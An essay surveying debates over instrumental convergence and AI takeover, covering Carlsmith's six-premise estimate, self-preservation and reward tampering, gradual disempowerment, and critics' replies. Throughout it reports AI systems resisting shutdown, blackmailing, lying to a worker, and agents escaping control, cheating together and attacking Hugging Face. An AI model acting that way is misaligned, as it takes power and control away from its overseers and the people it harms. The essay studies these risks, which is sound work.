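| 3. Systems that wouldn't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| 4. Some systems seek power in ways that do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
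| 5. This grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5% |
| 6. That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six | about 5% | 1% |

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, points out that instrumental convergence supports the third and fourth premises, but he argues that nobody has established it in a strong enough form. The third premise follows from the difficulty of finding a useful objective that power wouldn't serve, and the fourth applies instrumental convergence to systems whose objectives are slightly wrong.

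Convergence can't settle the other premises. The first two are about technology and commerce. Carlsmith's main doubt about the second was that collections of specialised programs might handle most tasks, leaving little demand for systems that plan. The fifth is about whether people would regain control, and the sixth about how bad it would be if they didn't.

Carlsmith illustrates the incentive to acquire resources with an experiment in which OpenAI trained two teams of AI agents to play hide-and-seek in a simulated world. The hiders earned rewards for staying out of sight, and the seekers for spotting them. The hiders learned to close off the entrances to their room with movable blocks. The seekers learned to get in with a ramp, and the hiders then learned to take the ramp first and lock it inside the room.

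The hiders couldn't use the ramp and gained only by keeping it from the seekers. An agent with opponents therefore has reason to control more than it can use, and Carlsmith suggests that this could matter between AI systems and humans. However, the experiment is weak evidence about planning because the simulated world was very simple, it is unclear how much the agents planned, if at all, and the researchers did nothing to discourage them from seizing objects.

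One objection to the fourth premise is that humans also make plans and understand power, yet few try to take over anything. Carlsmith replies that most people face legal punishment and rivals of roughly equal ability, and that they care about moral rules. Most people would cross the street to collect a billion-dollar cheque, though hardly anyone devotes a lifetime to building a billion-dollar company. He concludes that agents will usually seek power when it is easy to get.

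This reply explains the human case well, but it also limits the prediction. If an AI would have to fight for power, it might behave like the people who never start a company. Carlsmith also accepts that training might produce a system that never considers seizing power. He imagines an AI that runs an electrical grid and wrongly wants to send all the electricity to one town, but doesn't look for plans that involve taking control. He suspects this would be hard to arrange, because the system would have to understand how power could help it and consistently ignore this.

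### Would people regain control?

Multiplying Carlsmith's six figures gives about 5 percent. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10 percent. He has never put much weight on the exact number, and when he tried low and high values for each premise, the result ranged from about 1 percent to about 40 percent. In November 2025, in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he said he was substantially more worried about misalignment than what he took to be the median view at Anthropic.

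The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did. Multiplying the first four figures in each column gives a chance of a trillion-dollar failure of about 14 percent for Carlsmith and 10 percent for the superforecasters. They disagree much more about whether such a failure would lead to permanent disempowerment, which Carlsmith put at 40 percent and the superforecasters at 5 percent.

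These multiplications are only a rough guide. The superforecasters' six figures multiply to 0.2 percent, a fifth of their overall estimate. A gap like this can appear when many people's answers are combined separately for each question. Carlsmith also warns that people hesitate to give any premise a very high probability, so splitting an argument into more premises tends to lower the final probability. A catastrophe could also occur even if one of the premises were false.

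A trillion dollars in damage is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but far less than the loss of control over civilisation. Carlsmith takes the possibility of that larger loss seriously because he expects power-seeking systems to resist correction. A capable agent might copy itself, hide what it was doing or persuade people to leave it running, whereas contamination from a nuclear accident doesn't try to spread or to avoid the people cleaning it up.

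Early failures might frighten governments and companies into acting. But if safer systems were slower or more expensive, careful organisations would fall behind careless ones, which could keep causing new failures. Some misaligned systems might also behave well for years and seek power only after others had disrupted society enough to make the attempt worth the risk. The systems wouldn't have to conspire for the fifth premise to hold, because it is about their combined effect.

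People who couldn't remove such systems might agree to share power with them. Carlsmith doubts that this arrangement would last, because systems with long-term goals would still have reasons to increase their share. He thinks a world that had reached that point would already be in dire trouble.

### Agents that protect themselves

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) gives more attention to self-preservation. Its lead author, Yoshua Bengio, shared the 2018 Turing Award, computer science's top prize. The paper supports Carlsmith's second premise by describing leading AI companies' efforts to build agents that can plan and act across almost every task humans perform.

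An AI that wants to survive is in conflict with anyone who wants to be able to switch it off, even if it wants little else. Bengio and colleagues describe several ways an AI could come to want to survive. A harmless-sounding goal could give it a reason to protect itself, as in the coffee example. An AI trained to imitate people could pick up the human wish to survive. Someone could also build a self-preserving AI on purpose, to make money, to do harm or to have machines replace humanity. Only the first route relies on instrumental convergence.

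Another possibility is reward tampering. Developers often train AI systems by giving them a numerical reward for good results, and a capable system might take control of whatever produces the number and award itself the maximum. Even then, people could cut off the reward, so the system would have a reason to stop them and to secure the electricity and equipment it depended on. Bengio and colleagues cite a 2022 result that combining reward tampering with self-preservation is the best strategy for maximising reward, wherever feasible. That result describes an ideal reward maximiser, but a system could learn from rewards without coming to value them.

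Unlike Carlsmith, Bengio and colleagues don't estimate the probability of catastrophe. They appeal to the precautionary principle, which calls for great caution when an action might do extreme harm and nobody knows how likely that harm is. They propose a "Scientist AI" that would explain and predict events without pursuing goals in the world. If it worked, researchers could use it to speed up science and to check the actions of agents that other people built anyway.

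### What humans would lose

An AI could gain a great deal of power without taking any from humans. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales (2024) observes that instrumental convergence is about "power-to", the capacity to do things. A researcher who discovers a cure for cancer may become rich and able to do much more, and the patients can do more too. "Power-over" is the ability to make others do what they otherwise wouldn't, so it always requires someone who is subject to it. An argument that AI will gain power-to therefore needs a further step to show that humans will lose anything.

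Power over people doesn't always disempower them. Bales borrows the example of a basketball coach who decides how the players train, with their consent and for their benefit. In a talk described in the *Summary of our Workshop on Post-AGI Outcomes*, Ngo suggested aiming for something similar with AI, in the form of healthy relations between unequal beings, like those between a parent and a child.

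Bales separates three kinds of disempowerment:

- domination, in which AI systems have illegitimate power over people
- incapacitation, in which people lose the ability to build good lives, for instance because they can't get food or shelter
- disenfranchisement, in which humanity loses its influence over the direction of civilisation

These can occur separately. An AI might control people's work by paying them well, and restrict a few dangerous technologies, without making daily life much worse. Humans might also keep the Earth and live well on it while AI systems settled and controlled the rest of the galaxy. Humanity would then have lost its say over most of civilisation, but individual people might hardly notice.

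Bales deliberately leaves open how bad each outcome would be. If nearly everyone permanently lost the ability to live a decent life, that would be a catastrophe on almost any view. Disenfranchisement is harder to judge. Carlsmith defines an existential catastrophe, roughly, as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures civilisation could realistically have. By that standard, whether disenfranchisement is a catastrophe depends largely on what the AI systems would do with their control. Someone who cared mostly about life on Earth might find the galaxy example acceptable, while someone who cared about everything humans might have built there could regard it as an enormous loss.

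If AI agents dominated people but left them prosperous and able to win back control, that would be unjust but not an existential catastrophe. It could become one if the domination was permanent and led to either of the other outcomes. People may therefore have been imagining different kinds of disempowerment when they judged the final premise, which might explain some of the gap between Carlsmith's 95 percent and the superforecasters' 40 percent.

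AI systems might seek power over humans to use their labour or to stop them from interfering. Bales points out that both reasons apply only within a limited range of ability, which he calls the Goldilocks zone. A weak system can't control people, and a sufficiently strong one doesn't need their help and isn't threatened by their resistance. The zone might be brief or might not exist. A system beyond it could still take the resources people need to survive, as an indifferent optimiser would, but it would no longer be treating them as rivals.

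Even within the zone, force might not be an AI's best approach. If it attacked people, they might retaliate using the AI systems they still controlled, or ally with some AIs against others. Trade could give it access to human labour at less risk. This is perhaps the most serious problem for the idea of a takeover by rivals. Researchers could use models of bargaining and war to study whether an AI would do better to fight or to trade.

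Those who expect a takeover reply that if an AI's goals cover vast stretches of space and time, even slight human interference could set back those goals, so it might suppress people who posed little danger. AI systems might also find it easier to cooperate with one another than with humans, as OpenAI's agents did when they attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026. Bales thinks both questions are unsettled, and he guesses that AI won't seek power insatiably.

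### Natural selection among AI systems

In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks*, Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside (2023) discuss power-seeking under rogue AI, but treat evolution as part of a separate danger, the race between companies and between countries. In their view, natural selection could make AI systems more selfish, and such systems might eventually replace people, whom they would outmatch in many ways.

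Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, developed this argument in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023). Natural selection can occur among nonliving things if they vary, later generations keep features of earlier ones, and those features affect how widely each variant spreads. AI development seems to meet these conditions. Companies produce many different systems, base new ones on those that did well, and abandon the ones that customers don't want.

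Suppose that 1 percent of the AI agents in use tend to keep accounts, data and computing power after they finish a job, and that this makes them slightly more effective at the next one. As a result, each time companies replace their agents, the ratio of these hoarders to other agents rises by 10 percent. Hoarders would then make up about 54 percent of all agents after 50 rounds of replacement and more than 99 percent after 100. This could happen even if no agent understood why hoarding is useful and no company wanted it.

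Instrumental convergence plays a different role in this argument than in Carlsmith's. Resources are useful for almost any goal, but they also help an agent spread. An agent that hoards them can therefore become common without reasoning that they would serve its goals. "Selfish" describes the effect of its behaviour, whatever its motives. Selection can also favour traits unrelated to an AI's task, such as being difficult to replace.

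One objection is that people do the selecting, so customers could choose friendly and obedient AI systems, much as breeders turned wolves into dogs that mostly have those traits. But a company under pressure from competitors has to choose agents that make money, and it can reward obedience only where it can observe it. A trait that harms the public may not reduce the company's profits. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore recommend safety regulation, international coordination and public control of general-purpose AI, all of which could change the traits that competition favors.

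It is much less clear how quickly this would happen. The 10 percent advantage in the example is invented. Developers can also retrain a system as soon as they notice an unwanted habit, whereas dog breeders needed many generations. Selection is more worrying for traits that nobody notices or that everyone finds profitable.

### Companies that no longer need people

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like* (2021), the AI researcher Andrew Critch described how competition might lead to disaster. His story begins with companies using AI to automate their management. The automated companies are faster and cheaper, so those that keep people in charge have to automate too or go out of business. The automated companies mine materials, produce energy and build machines, which they increasingly sell to one another.

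At first people benefit from excellent products. The companies then become so complicated that nobody can tell whether they are still serving human interests. By the time it is clear that they aren't, people depend on the companies to stay alive and can't shut them down. The companies gradually use up or destroy things that humans need and machines don't, such as farmland, drinking water and oxygen, until humans can no longer survive.

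Critch told several versions of this story, changing which part of business AI takes over first, to show that the ending doesn't depend on any particular company or AI system. If one company refuses to automate, another takes its customers. He called this kind of pattern a "robust agent-agnostic process", meaning that it leads to much the same result whichever agents take part.

The companies in the story collect resources because they need them to produce goods and stay in business, which is instrumental convergence at the level of the company. The AI systems inside them might each do only a narrow job and never consider seizing power. People die as a side effect, much as they do in the story of the indifferent optimiser, although no single AI is powerful enough to cause this alone.

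Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues gave a broader account in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), arguing that institutions serve people partly because they depend on them. Companies need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and cultures need people to create and pass on ideas. A government that neglects its citizens today risks strikes or lost revenue, which restrains it even between elections.

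AI could remove these restraints one by one. If machines do most of the work, a government can get its revenue from the companies that own them, much as some oil-rich states rely on oil and respond less to their citizens. Changes in one part of society can also speed up changes in another. Companies with fewer workers to satisfy can spend more on lobbying, and new laws can then make it easier to replace the remaining workers. People might keep the right to vote while election results mattered less and less.

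This account hardly uses instrumental convergence. States and companies already compete for money and security, and AI lets them do so with fewer people. The AI systems could fully obey the organisations that run them, so making each system follow its instructions would not solve the problem. It might even make it easier for those organisations to do without human employees, who sometimes refuse instructions.

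### Whether good values can compete

People could lose their jobs without losing control. A retired investor does no work for a company but can still own part of it, and humans might likewise own the AI systems that replaced them. Carlsmith examined this possibility in a July 2025 talk, published as *Video and transcript of talk on "Can goodness compete?"*.

Carlsmith is confident that human labour will eventually be hopelessly uncompetitive for almost every job. Human values could still survive, in principle, if AI systems worked on behalf of people. He asks the audience to imagine parents who hire a security guard to protect their children. The guard does the work, but the parents' love for their children determines what the work is for.

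Competition might also do damage that everyone regrets. Two countries in an arms race may both wish they had spent the money on something else, and companies or settlers in space might waste resources rushing to get ahead. Carlsmith is fairly optimistic about these cases, because all participants would gain from an agreement to stop, and better technology might make such agreements easier to enforce.

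This is also the most hopeful answer to Critch's story. The owners of the automated companies need water and oxygen like everyone else, and AI systems that served them well could warn them and help them agree on limits. Kulveit and colleagues give a reason for doubt, which is that people would have to reach and enforce the agreement through institutions that had already become less responsive to them. The agreement would therefore have a better chance if it were made while governments still depended on their citizens.

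Carlsmith is more worried about agents that have nothing to gain from an agreement. He starts from the AI researcher Paul Christiano's strategy-stealing assumption, which holds that agents with good values can copy whatever methods make other agents successful. Someone who wants to fill the universe with happiness can gather resources in the same way as a paperclip maximiser. The two differ only in what they finally do with the resources, so neither has an advantage in gathering them.

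The assumption fails if holding certain values gives an agent an advantage. Carlsmith's main example is a "locust", an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. A locust might burn an entire galaxy to reach the next galaxy 1 percent sooner. A paperclip maximiser would never do that, because it needs the galaxy for paperclips. It would readily agree to a slower race, but the locust would refuse because it doesn't care about the waste.

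Those with good values could also be at a disadvantage because they might refuse to lie, spend time considering whether they were right, or have fragile human bodies to protect. Even small disadvantages could matter if each success made the next one easier.

Instrumental convergence helps explain why locusts might win. Most agents gather power as a means to other goals, and eventually have to spend some of it on those goals. A locust has no goal beyond gathering power, so it can put everything it has into gaining more. Competition could also gradually make ordinary agents more like locusts, by favouring those that had begun to value growth for its own sake. An AI that never planned a takeover could become dangerous in this way, though Carlsmith is discussing the very distant future and doesn't claim that this outcome is certain.

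One way to prevent this would be to forbid anyone to create locusts, or to limit reproduction, military power and the settlement of space. Carlsmith finds such measures frightening, since whoever enforced them would need a lot of control and might become a tyrant or end all progress. He still thinks the best futures probably require some limits. Limits would be less necessary if a settled galaxy were easy to defend, because its inhabitants could then ignore locusts elsewhere. Some people have told him they are confident that defense would be easy, but he isn't.

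More hopefully, competition itself may reward some of the things people value. Locusts would need intelligence to build spaceships, and Carlsmith thinks they might well be conscious. In a December 2025 talk, published as *When Does Competition Lead to Recognizable Values* (2026), Beren Millidge asked how human values might survive in a world of many competing AIs.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of the talk, *When does competition lead to recognisable values*, took parts of it to suggest that competition might eventually favour friendship, love and play, and disagreed. An AI that acquires more computer chips can use them to run more copies of itself, which can then go after still more chips. Humans have never been able to do this. They have always needed other people's help, and may have learned to care about one another partly for that reason.

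## How critics read the difference between indifference and rivalry

Gorillas, drained ponds and arms races are all examples from human history. Anyone who reasons from them assumes that a very capable machine would treat people much as people have treated other species and one another. Some scientists think the debate goes wrong by relying on this assumption.

### Whether machines would want to dominate

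In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, published in Scientific American in 2019, the AI researcher Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador argued that fears of an AI takeover confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The two went together in our ancestors, violent primates for whom intelligence was a route to status and children. But LeCun and Zador held that intelligence is only the ability to learn and apply knowledge in pursuit of a goal. In their view, AI systems didn't need a survival instinct because they never went through the natural selection that gave animals one, so their intelligence can serve whatever goals people give them.

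Other intelligent animals seem to support the distinction. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear hierarchy, while the males fight over mates. Female orangutans don't seek dominance either. LeCun and Zador suggest that the urge to dominate has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence, and add that the people who seek power are rarely the smartest. The psychologist Steven Pinker had made a similar complaint in 2015, writing that stories of AI catastrophe project an alpha-male mentality onto the idea of intelligence.

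Most people who worry about AI takeover would accept nearly all of this. The claim that intelligence supplies means rather than goals is close to the orthogonality thesis. In an online debate about LeCun and Zador's article, Russell answered with his coffee robot, which needs no drive to dominate. LeCun replied that only a very foolish engineer would give a powerful machine an open-ended objective with no safeguards, and that engineers could add more if it behaved badly. This is a better defence than the elephant example, but it is a different argument. It depends on whether people can correct a machine's goals in time, not on whether they are projecting human drives onto it.

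The charge that people are projecting a human drive for dominance onto AI counts against one kind of rival, an AI that wants power for its own sake. It doesn't apply to an indifferent optimiser, which has no more wish to dominate people than a builder has to dominate frogs, or to a rival that wants control as a means to something else. The hide-and-seek agents in OpenAI's experiment had no drive for dominance, but they locked up the ramp to keep their opponents from using it.

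The point about evolution is also weaker now. Language models learn from text written by people, who did evolve, and could pick up human attitudes to death and status from it. And if Hendrycks is right about competition between companies, a kind of natural selection may already be acting on AI systems.

In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Amanda Gefter argues that tales of AI that wants to survive, seizes resources and manipulates people reveal more about the people who tell them than about language models. She begins with a story that the historian Yuval Noah Harari told on television. In his account, OpenAI's GPT-4 couldn't solve a captcha, a puzzle that websites use to keep out robots, so it hired a human worker to solve it and claimed to have a vision impairment. Gefter calls the story wildly misleading and cites transcripts from the Alignment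 Research Center, which ran the experiment. If researchers directed much of what the model did, the episode is poor evidence that it had a will of its own. But instrumental convergence doesn't require such a will, only that the lie be useful for completing the task, whoever set it.

In *Enlightenment Now* (2018), Pinker raised a separate objection to the paperclip story. He argued that it requires engineers who are clever enough to build a superintelligence but foolish enough to give it control of the world without testing it, and a machine that can master chemistry and human psychology but cannot understand an ordinary instruction. Pinker misreads the story on the second point, since the AI in it may understand exactly what its makers meant and have no reason to act on it. His point about the engineers is harder to dismiss, because it depends on how much testing would reveal.

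All of these critics think AI can do harm. LeCun and Zador expect armies to use it as a weapon, cite a prediction that it could eventually displace 47 percent of US jobs, and imagine superintelligent robots fighting a third world war, though they say the robots would remain under human command. Similarly, the journalist Carl Franzen, in *Why I'm not worried about AI killing us all* (2026), is more afraid of people who use AI to oppress, hurt and kill other people. Two months before he wrote this, OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face without anyone telling them to, which counts against the idea that AI does only what its owners command.

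The science-fiction writer Ted Chiang saw a different projection in the paperclip story. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear*, a 2017 essay for BuzzFeed News, he discussed Elon Musk's version, in which a strawberry-picking AI covers the world in strawberry fields. Chiang observed that this AI behaves like a technology company, pursuing growth at any cost without considering whether it should. He thought executives found the story plausible because they already worked for organisations that act this way. Nick Couldry makes a related argument in *The Real AI Misalignment Problem Is Capitalism* (Jacobin, 2026). When people at AI companies warn that their models are running out of control, he sees a problem the industry finds harder to admit, the rise of predatory computing power driven only by profit.

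Explaining why executives believe a story doesn't show that it is false. Chiang's comparison may even help the people he criticises, since a company that poisons a river without wishing anyone ill is a real example of harm through indifference. The same company is also a rival when it lobbies against regulation or outbids farmers for land. However, it depends on employees, customers and courts, any of which can restrain it, while the AI feared in both the indifference and rivalry accounts no longer has that kind of dependence.

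### Whether the paperclip maximiser is out of date

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's CEO, accepts that advanced AI could be catastrophic but thinks theorists have described the wrong kind of machine. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei (2026) compares powerful AI to the sudden appearance of a country of 50 million people, all far more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He thinks it would be absurd not to worry about what such a country wanted. But he objects that theorists who make the usual argument for power-seeking treat a vague point about incentives as proof. They assume that an AI is "monomaniacally focused on a single, coherent, narrow goal" and pursues it by cleanly calculating consequences. He reports that Anthropic's researchers have found AI models to be much more psychologically complex.

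In *Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), the law professor Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein explain how the older model came to look dated. They say the classic arguments took shape when the most advanced learning algorithms did things like rank search results. With little else to go on, theorists treated an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals. Language models learn by imitating human text, so one would expect their goals to resemble human ones, and in conversation they mostly seem to.

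Today's models don't behave like maximisers. In one version of Bostrom's story, an AI has to make exactly one million paperclips. Because it can never be sure it has finished, it eventually converts the whole solar system into equipment for counting them. Salib and Goldstein find it hard to imagine a modern language model doing this.

Some critics also doubt that an AI would rush to improve itself. An AI that builds a more powerful successor can't guarantee that the successor will share its goals, which is the same problem human developers face now. This is a good reason for an AI to be careful, but a weaker reason for it never to improve itself. Omohundro already expected such systems to study themselves closely before making changes, and an AI might eventually work out how to make those changes safely.

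*On The Adolescence of Technology* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Yudkowsky's reply to the criticism that the argument assumes a single-minded AI. He says theorists used a superintelligence with one goal because it made the mechanics easier to explain. An AI might instead score a plan by adding twice the expected number of paperclips, three times the expected number of staples and a thousand times the expected number of giant mechanical clocks. More steel and electricity would raise that total too, so in his view an AI with a hundred goals would behave just as dangerously as an AI with one.

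This deals with the number of goals but not with the other half of Amodei's complaint, about how an AI chooses what to do. An AI whose job is to write software might see that seizing more computers would slightly raise its chance of finishing, and still just write the code, because training has given it the habits of a good programmer and no urge to maximise that chance. People often pass up things that would help them achieve their goals, as Gallow does with making a billion dollars.

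*No instrumental convergence without AI psychology* makes the point more generally, rejecting the view that convergence arises from reality itself, whatever goes on inside the AI. Even if most plans that would achieve something very difficult are dangerous, whether an AI selects a dangerous one depends on its goals, its habits and how it computes its next action. The essay doesn't claim that AI is safe or that advanced systems will avoid dangerous plans.

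Mowshowitz expects the complexity to disappear. He thinks an AI's odd psychology is a way of coping with its limitations, and that a sufficiently advanced system would "get over it" and act more or less optimally, as people do when they become very good at something. He adds that an AI that cared about virtue or followed moral rules would also see that power was useful. The comparison with human experts only partly supports his argument, because a chess grandmaster who plays close to optimally may be as muddled as anyone else away from the board.

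Salib and Goldstein may have a better argument for his side. Newer reasoning models are also trained with rewards for long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the result. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, a program that mastered board games with strategies people sometimes found incomprehensible. If early models were humanlike because they imitated people, training for results could make later models less humanlike. Experiments are needed to determine whether this has happened.

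In Salib and Goldstein's view, even humanlike AI could be very dangerous, since humans fight wars. People and AI systems will want some of the same scarce resources, and each side will have reasons to cooperate and reasons to use force. Which reasons prevail may depend on what each side expects the other to do. They therefore focus less on the indifferent optimiser and more on the rival agent. A more humanlike AI is less like a paperclip maximiser, but it is easier to imagine it competing as people do.

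Several of Amodei's fears fit neither indifference nor rivalry. A model might absorb the idea of rebellion from science fiction, or conclude that humans deserve extermination for what they do to animals. It might decide it is in a video game where the goal is to defeat all other players. It might develop a personality that we would call paranoid or violent in a person. Such an AI could kill people without competing for resources or treating them as raw material. Amodei thinks it is enough for concern that some of an AI's behaviour will be persistent and focused, and that some will be destructive.

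He also doubts that good AI systems would reliably keep bad ones in check. Companies train their models in similar ways, and perhaps from only a few base models, so many systems could fail at the same time for the same reason. Under the rival picture, this would help explain why AI agents might not simply oppose one another, since those with a shared flaw could cause trouble together without negotiating an alliance.

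### Whether the thesis can be tested

If single-minded AI and muddled AI both fit instrumental convergence, it is fair to ask what evidence would count against it. In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) ask Yudkowsky and Soares a version of this question. The three founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, and they begin by noting that critics accuse them of helping to destroy the world.

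Critics argue that because Yudkowsky and Soares have a theory about what current training methods produce, it ought to predict something about current systems. They don't demand an example of a hostile superintelligence. But millions of people use AI every day in situations that its training never covered, and developers keep giving it new tools, yet people rarely, if ever, catch an AI plotting to kill everyone.

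The online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists several cases as evidence of alien motives: Claude Opus 4 resorting to blackmail, several models choosing to kill a person in a hypothetical scenario to preserve themselves, Grok making antisemitic remarks, and ChatGPT flattering its users. Barnett and colleagues reply that all of this is recognisably human, since people also blackmail, flatter and express antisemitism. The list therefore fits a theory of human drives better than a theory of alien ones.

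Yudkowsky and Soares say a model's friendliness is weak evidence about its goals, because developers repeatedly trained it until it sounded friendly. Barnett and colleagues think one could doubt anybody on those grounds. They say a coworker who brings home-made cookies to the office might be trying to poison everyone, but nobody should believe that without specific evidence. The comparison is less secure than it looks, because we trust the cookies only after long experience with coworkers, hardly any of whom are poisoners. Nobody has comparable experience with AI systems that could have taken over the world and did not.

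Barnett and colleagues also criticise the comparison between training and natural selection, but for a different reason from Carlsmith's. Natural selection can act only on genes, which contain none of what an animal learns during its life, whereas gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network, can adjust every connection in the network directly. They think this is closer to how a human brain learns, and that what people learn is fairly predictable. For example, a child raised in a culture where everyone condemns lending money at interest will very probably condemn it too. That seems right, but upbringing also produces hypocrites, and developers can check an AI's behaviour more easily than its reasons.

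This disagreement matters most for Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that people will get only one try. They argue that developers can test a safety method on a weak AI, but the method must still work once the AI is strong enough to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues see no sharp line between those stages. They give the example of Microsoft, which can't easily take over the world but which nobody can simply switch off. They expect AI systems to spend a long time in that middle range, where people can notice problems and fix them, as OpenAI did between GPT-1 and GPT-5.

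One reader of the essay's repost on the Effective Altruism Forum argued that some risks can't show up in weak systems. If today's models aren't capable enough to deceive their trainers in ways people can already describe, the absence of such deception proves little about later models. Another reader thought the argument about alien motives was a distraction, because any single human who became superintelligent might be a disaster for everyone else simply by wanting different things.

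Events have since given both sides more to argue about. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) describes AI agents that broke loose inside OpenAI, acquired resources and internet access, cheated on tasks together and investigated their own mortality. These behaviors are much closer to the means on Omohundro's list than anything Barnett and colleagues had to explain in 2025, but they are not evidence of a plan to kill everyone. Barnett and colleagues had also said that the most plausible risks were those with precedents in existing systems, such as cheating on tests.

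In October 2026, a writer who uses the name Arepo made a more sweeping criticism in *Instrumental convergence is incoherent*. Arepo (2026) groups the thesis with other confident predictions made before there was data, which have a very poor record. Arepo finds the thesis's definition so murky that it may never have predicted anything, and suspects that nobody can repair it. Even on the most charitable interpretation, Arepo argues, it is a bad general model of how AI behaves. People who worry about AI takeover still rely on it heavily, and Arepo extends the complaint to their accounts of the Hugging Face attack. The post proposes replacing the thesis with a framework that has more evidence behind it. Arepo, who admits to not being an expert, also worries that takeover scenarios do harm by encouraging warlike and nationalistic feeling.

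Calling the thesis "incoherent" is too strong. Benson-Tilsen and Soares proved a precise version of it for their model world, and philosophers have examined other versions using decision theory. Defenders also point out that the same kind of reasoning works well in economics and computer security, where people with very different aims predictably go after money or passwords. But Arepo is right that writers switch between different claims under one name. The claim that resources are useful for most goals is close to a truism. The claim that a trained AI will seek them is a prediction that could be false. It is a much bolder prediction that the AI will seek them until humans have permanently lost control, and evidence that it will seek resources doesn't automatically support that prediction.

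Some defenders made a testable prediction that agents would adopt convergent strategies, such as resisting shutdown, once they broadly understood their own situation. Language models arguably have that understanding now. If models that plainly understood what shutdown meant never resisted it under any circumstances, that would count against the prediction. It wouldn't settle what a superintelligence would do, so both sides can interpret the same experiment as consistent with their views.

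### Whether it is fair to call AI alien

The economist Robin Hanson objects to the terms of the debate. In essays from 2023, including *What Are Reasonable AI Fears?*, he argued that much of the fear of AI is an ordinary fear of those who are different. People hear that AI systems may become very capable and very unlike us, he says, and want to control them. Hanson prefers to see AI systems as descendants, or "mind children", because people make them and they inherit much of human culture.

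On this view, losing control to AI is less unusual than it sounds, because every generation has lost control of the world to a later one with somewhat different values. A medieval villager would probably find much of modern life appalling, but few people today think the villager's values should have bound us for ever. Anyone who says it would be a catastrophe for AI systems to make the decisions, simply because their values have drifted from ours, is taking one side in a dispute between generations. Hanson doesn't want AI systems to kill anybody. He has argued since 2009 that people should care more about whether machines obey the law than about whether machines share their values, just as someone who retires abroad depends more on the neighbours respecting property than on their liking pensioners.

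Carlsmith replied in a series of essays, *Otherness and Control in the Age of AGI* (2024). He concedes that people have often done terrible things to those they regarded as alien, and that AI systems might themselves deserve moral concern. He also accepts that the usual argument applies more widely than its defenders tend to admit. If a superintelligence with slightly wrong values would ruin the future, then one that perfectly served your neighbour might also ruin it by your standards, which would put each person in conflict with everyone else rather than humans in conflict with machines.

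Carlsmith nevertheless thinks there is something to fear besides difference. One of his essays discusses Timothy Treadwell, who spent many summers living affectionately among grizzly bears in Alaska until one of them killed and ate him. Carlsmith admires some of Treadwell's gentleness, but the bear was still dangerous. On this view, an AI would be an enemy if it killed people or took what belongs to them, which we would also object to in a human. Carlsmith thinks people should be ready to tolerate an AI that had very odd values but kept to its own property.

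This answer works best for cases in which AI systems use violence. It applies less clearly to a peaceful succession, in which people sell their companies, have fewer children and leave more and more decisions to AI until hardly any human influence remains. Hanson might see this as an inheritance, while Kulveit and colleagues see it as disempowerment, so they could disagree about whether it was a disaster even if they agreed about everything that happened.

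Dan Hendrycks thinks partiality towards humans is worth defending. In *Suicidal Compassion* (2026), he warns that utilitarians at AI companies imagine a universe full of blissful AIs and might risk human extinction to bring it about. Utilitarians hold, roughly, that the best outcome is the one with the most total well-being, whoever enjoys it. Suppose the energy that supports one happy person could instead run a thousand equally happy AI systems. A utilitarian who was sure those systems were conscious would have a strong reason to prefer them, and might accept a gamble with human survival that most people would refuse.

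The danger Hendrycks describes comes from people, so neither indifference nor rivalry quite captures it. The AI systems needn't be hostile or even ambitious if their makers are content to be replaced by them. This preference also differs from Hanson's tolerance of change, since someone can decline to control the distant future without wanting to hasten humanity's replacement. How serious the threat is depends on how many people at these companies hold such views and how much influence they have. But the warning does show that neutrality between humans and AI has a drawback, because a person who refuses on principle to favour humans has fewer arguments against a colleague who is ready to give them up.

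### What people would do about it

Someone who expects an indifferent optimiser with overwhelming power would see little use in a treaty with it, because it would keep the agreement only while that suited its goal, and humans could offer nothing it couldn't take. On this view, protection has to come before the system exists, which is why MIRI wants a long delay. A common objection is that countries could cheat on it. Felix Choussat's *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* answers that the United States and China needn't wait for futuristic monitoring technology, because they could give auditors comprehensive access to the major AI companies.

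If AI systems are more like rivals, it makes sense to give them a reason to keep the peace. Salib and Goldstein would start by letting sufficiently capable systems make contracts, hold property and bring certain kinds of lawsuits. An AI that owns property and can hold people to their promises has more to lose from a conflict. Salib and Goldstein call the wider project "cultural alignment" because it relies on laws and institutions as well as technical work.

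Legal rights could also make it easier for AI to displace people peacefully. Mowshowitz expects AI systems as capable as Amodei's imaginary country to quickly gain control of a growing share of resources just by taking part in the economy. Property rights would then prevent a war and speed up the slow loss of control that Critch and Kulveit describe. Politicians may not grant AI these rights anyway. Several US states have moved to ban legal status for AI, though Heather Alexander argues in *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* that they should keep their options open.

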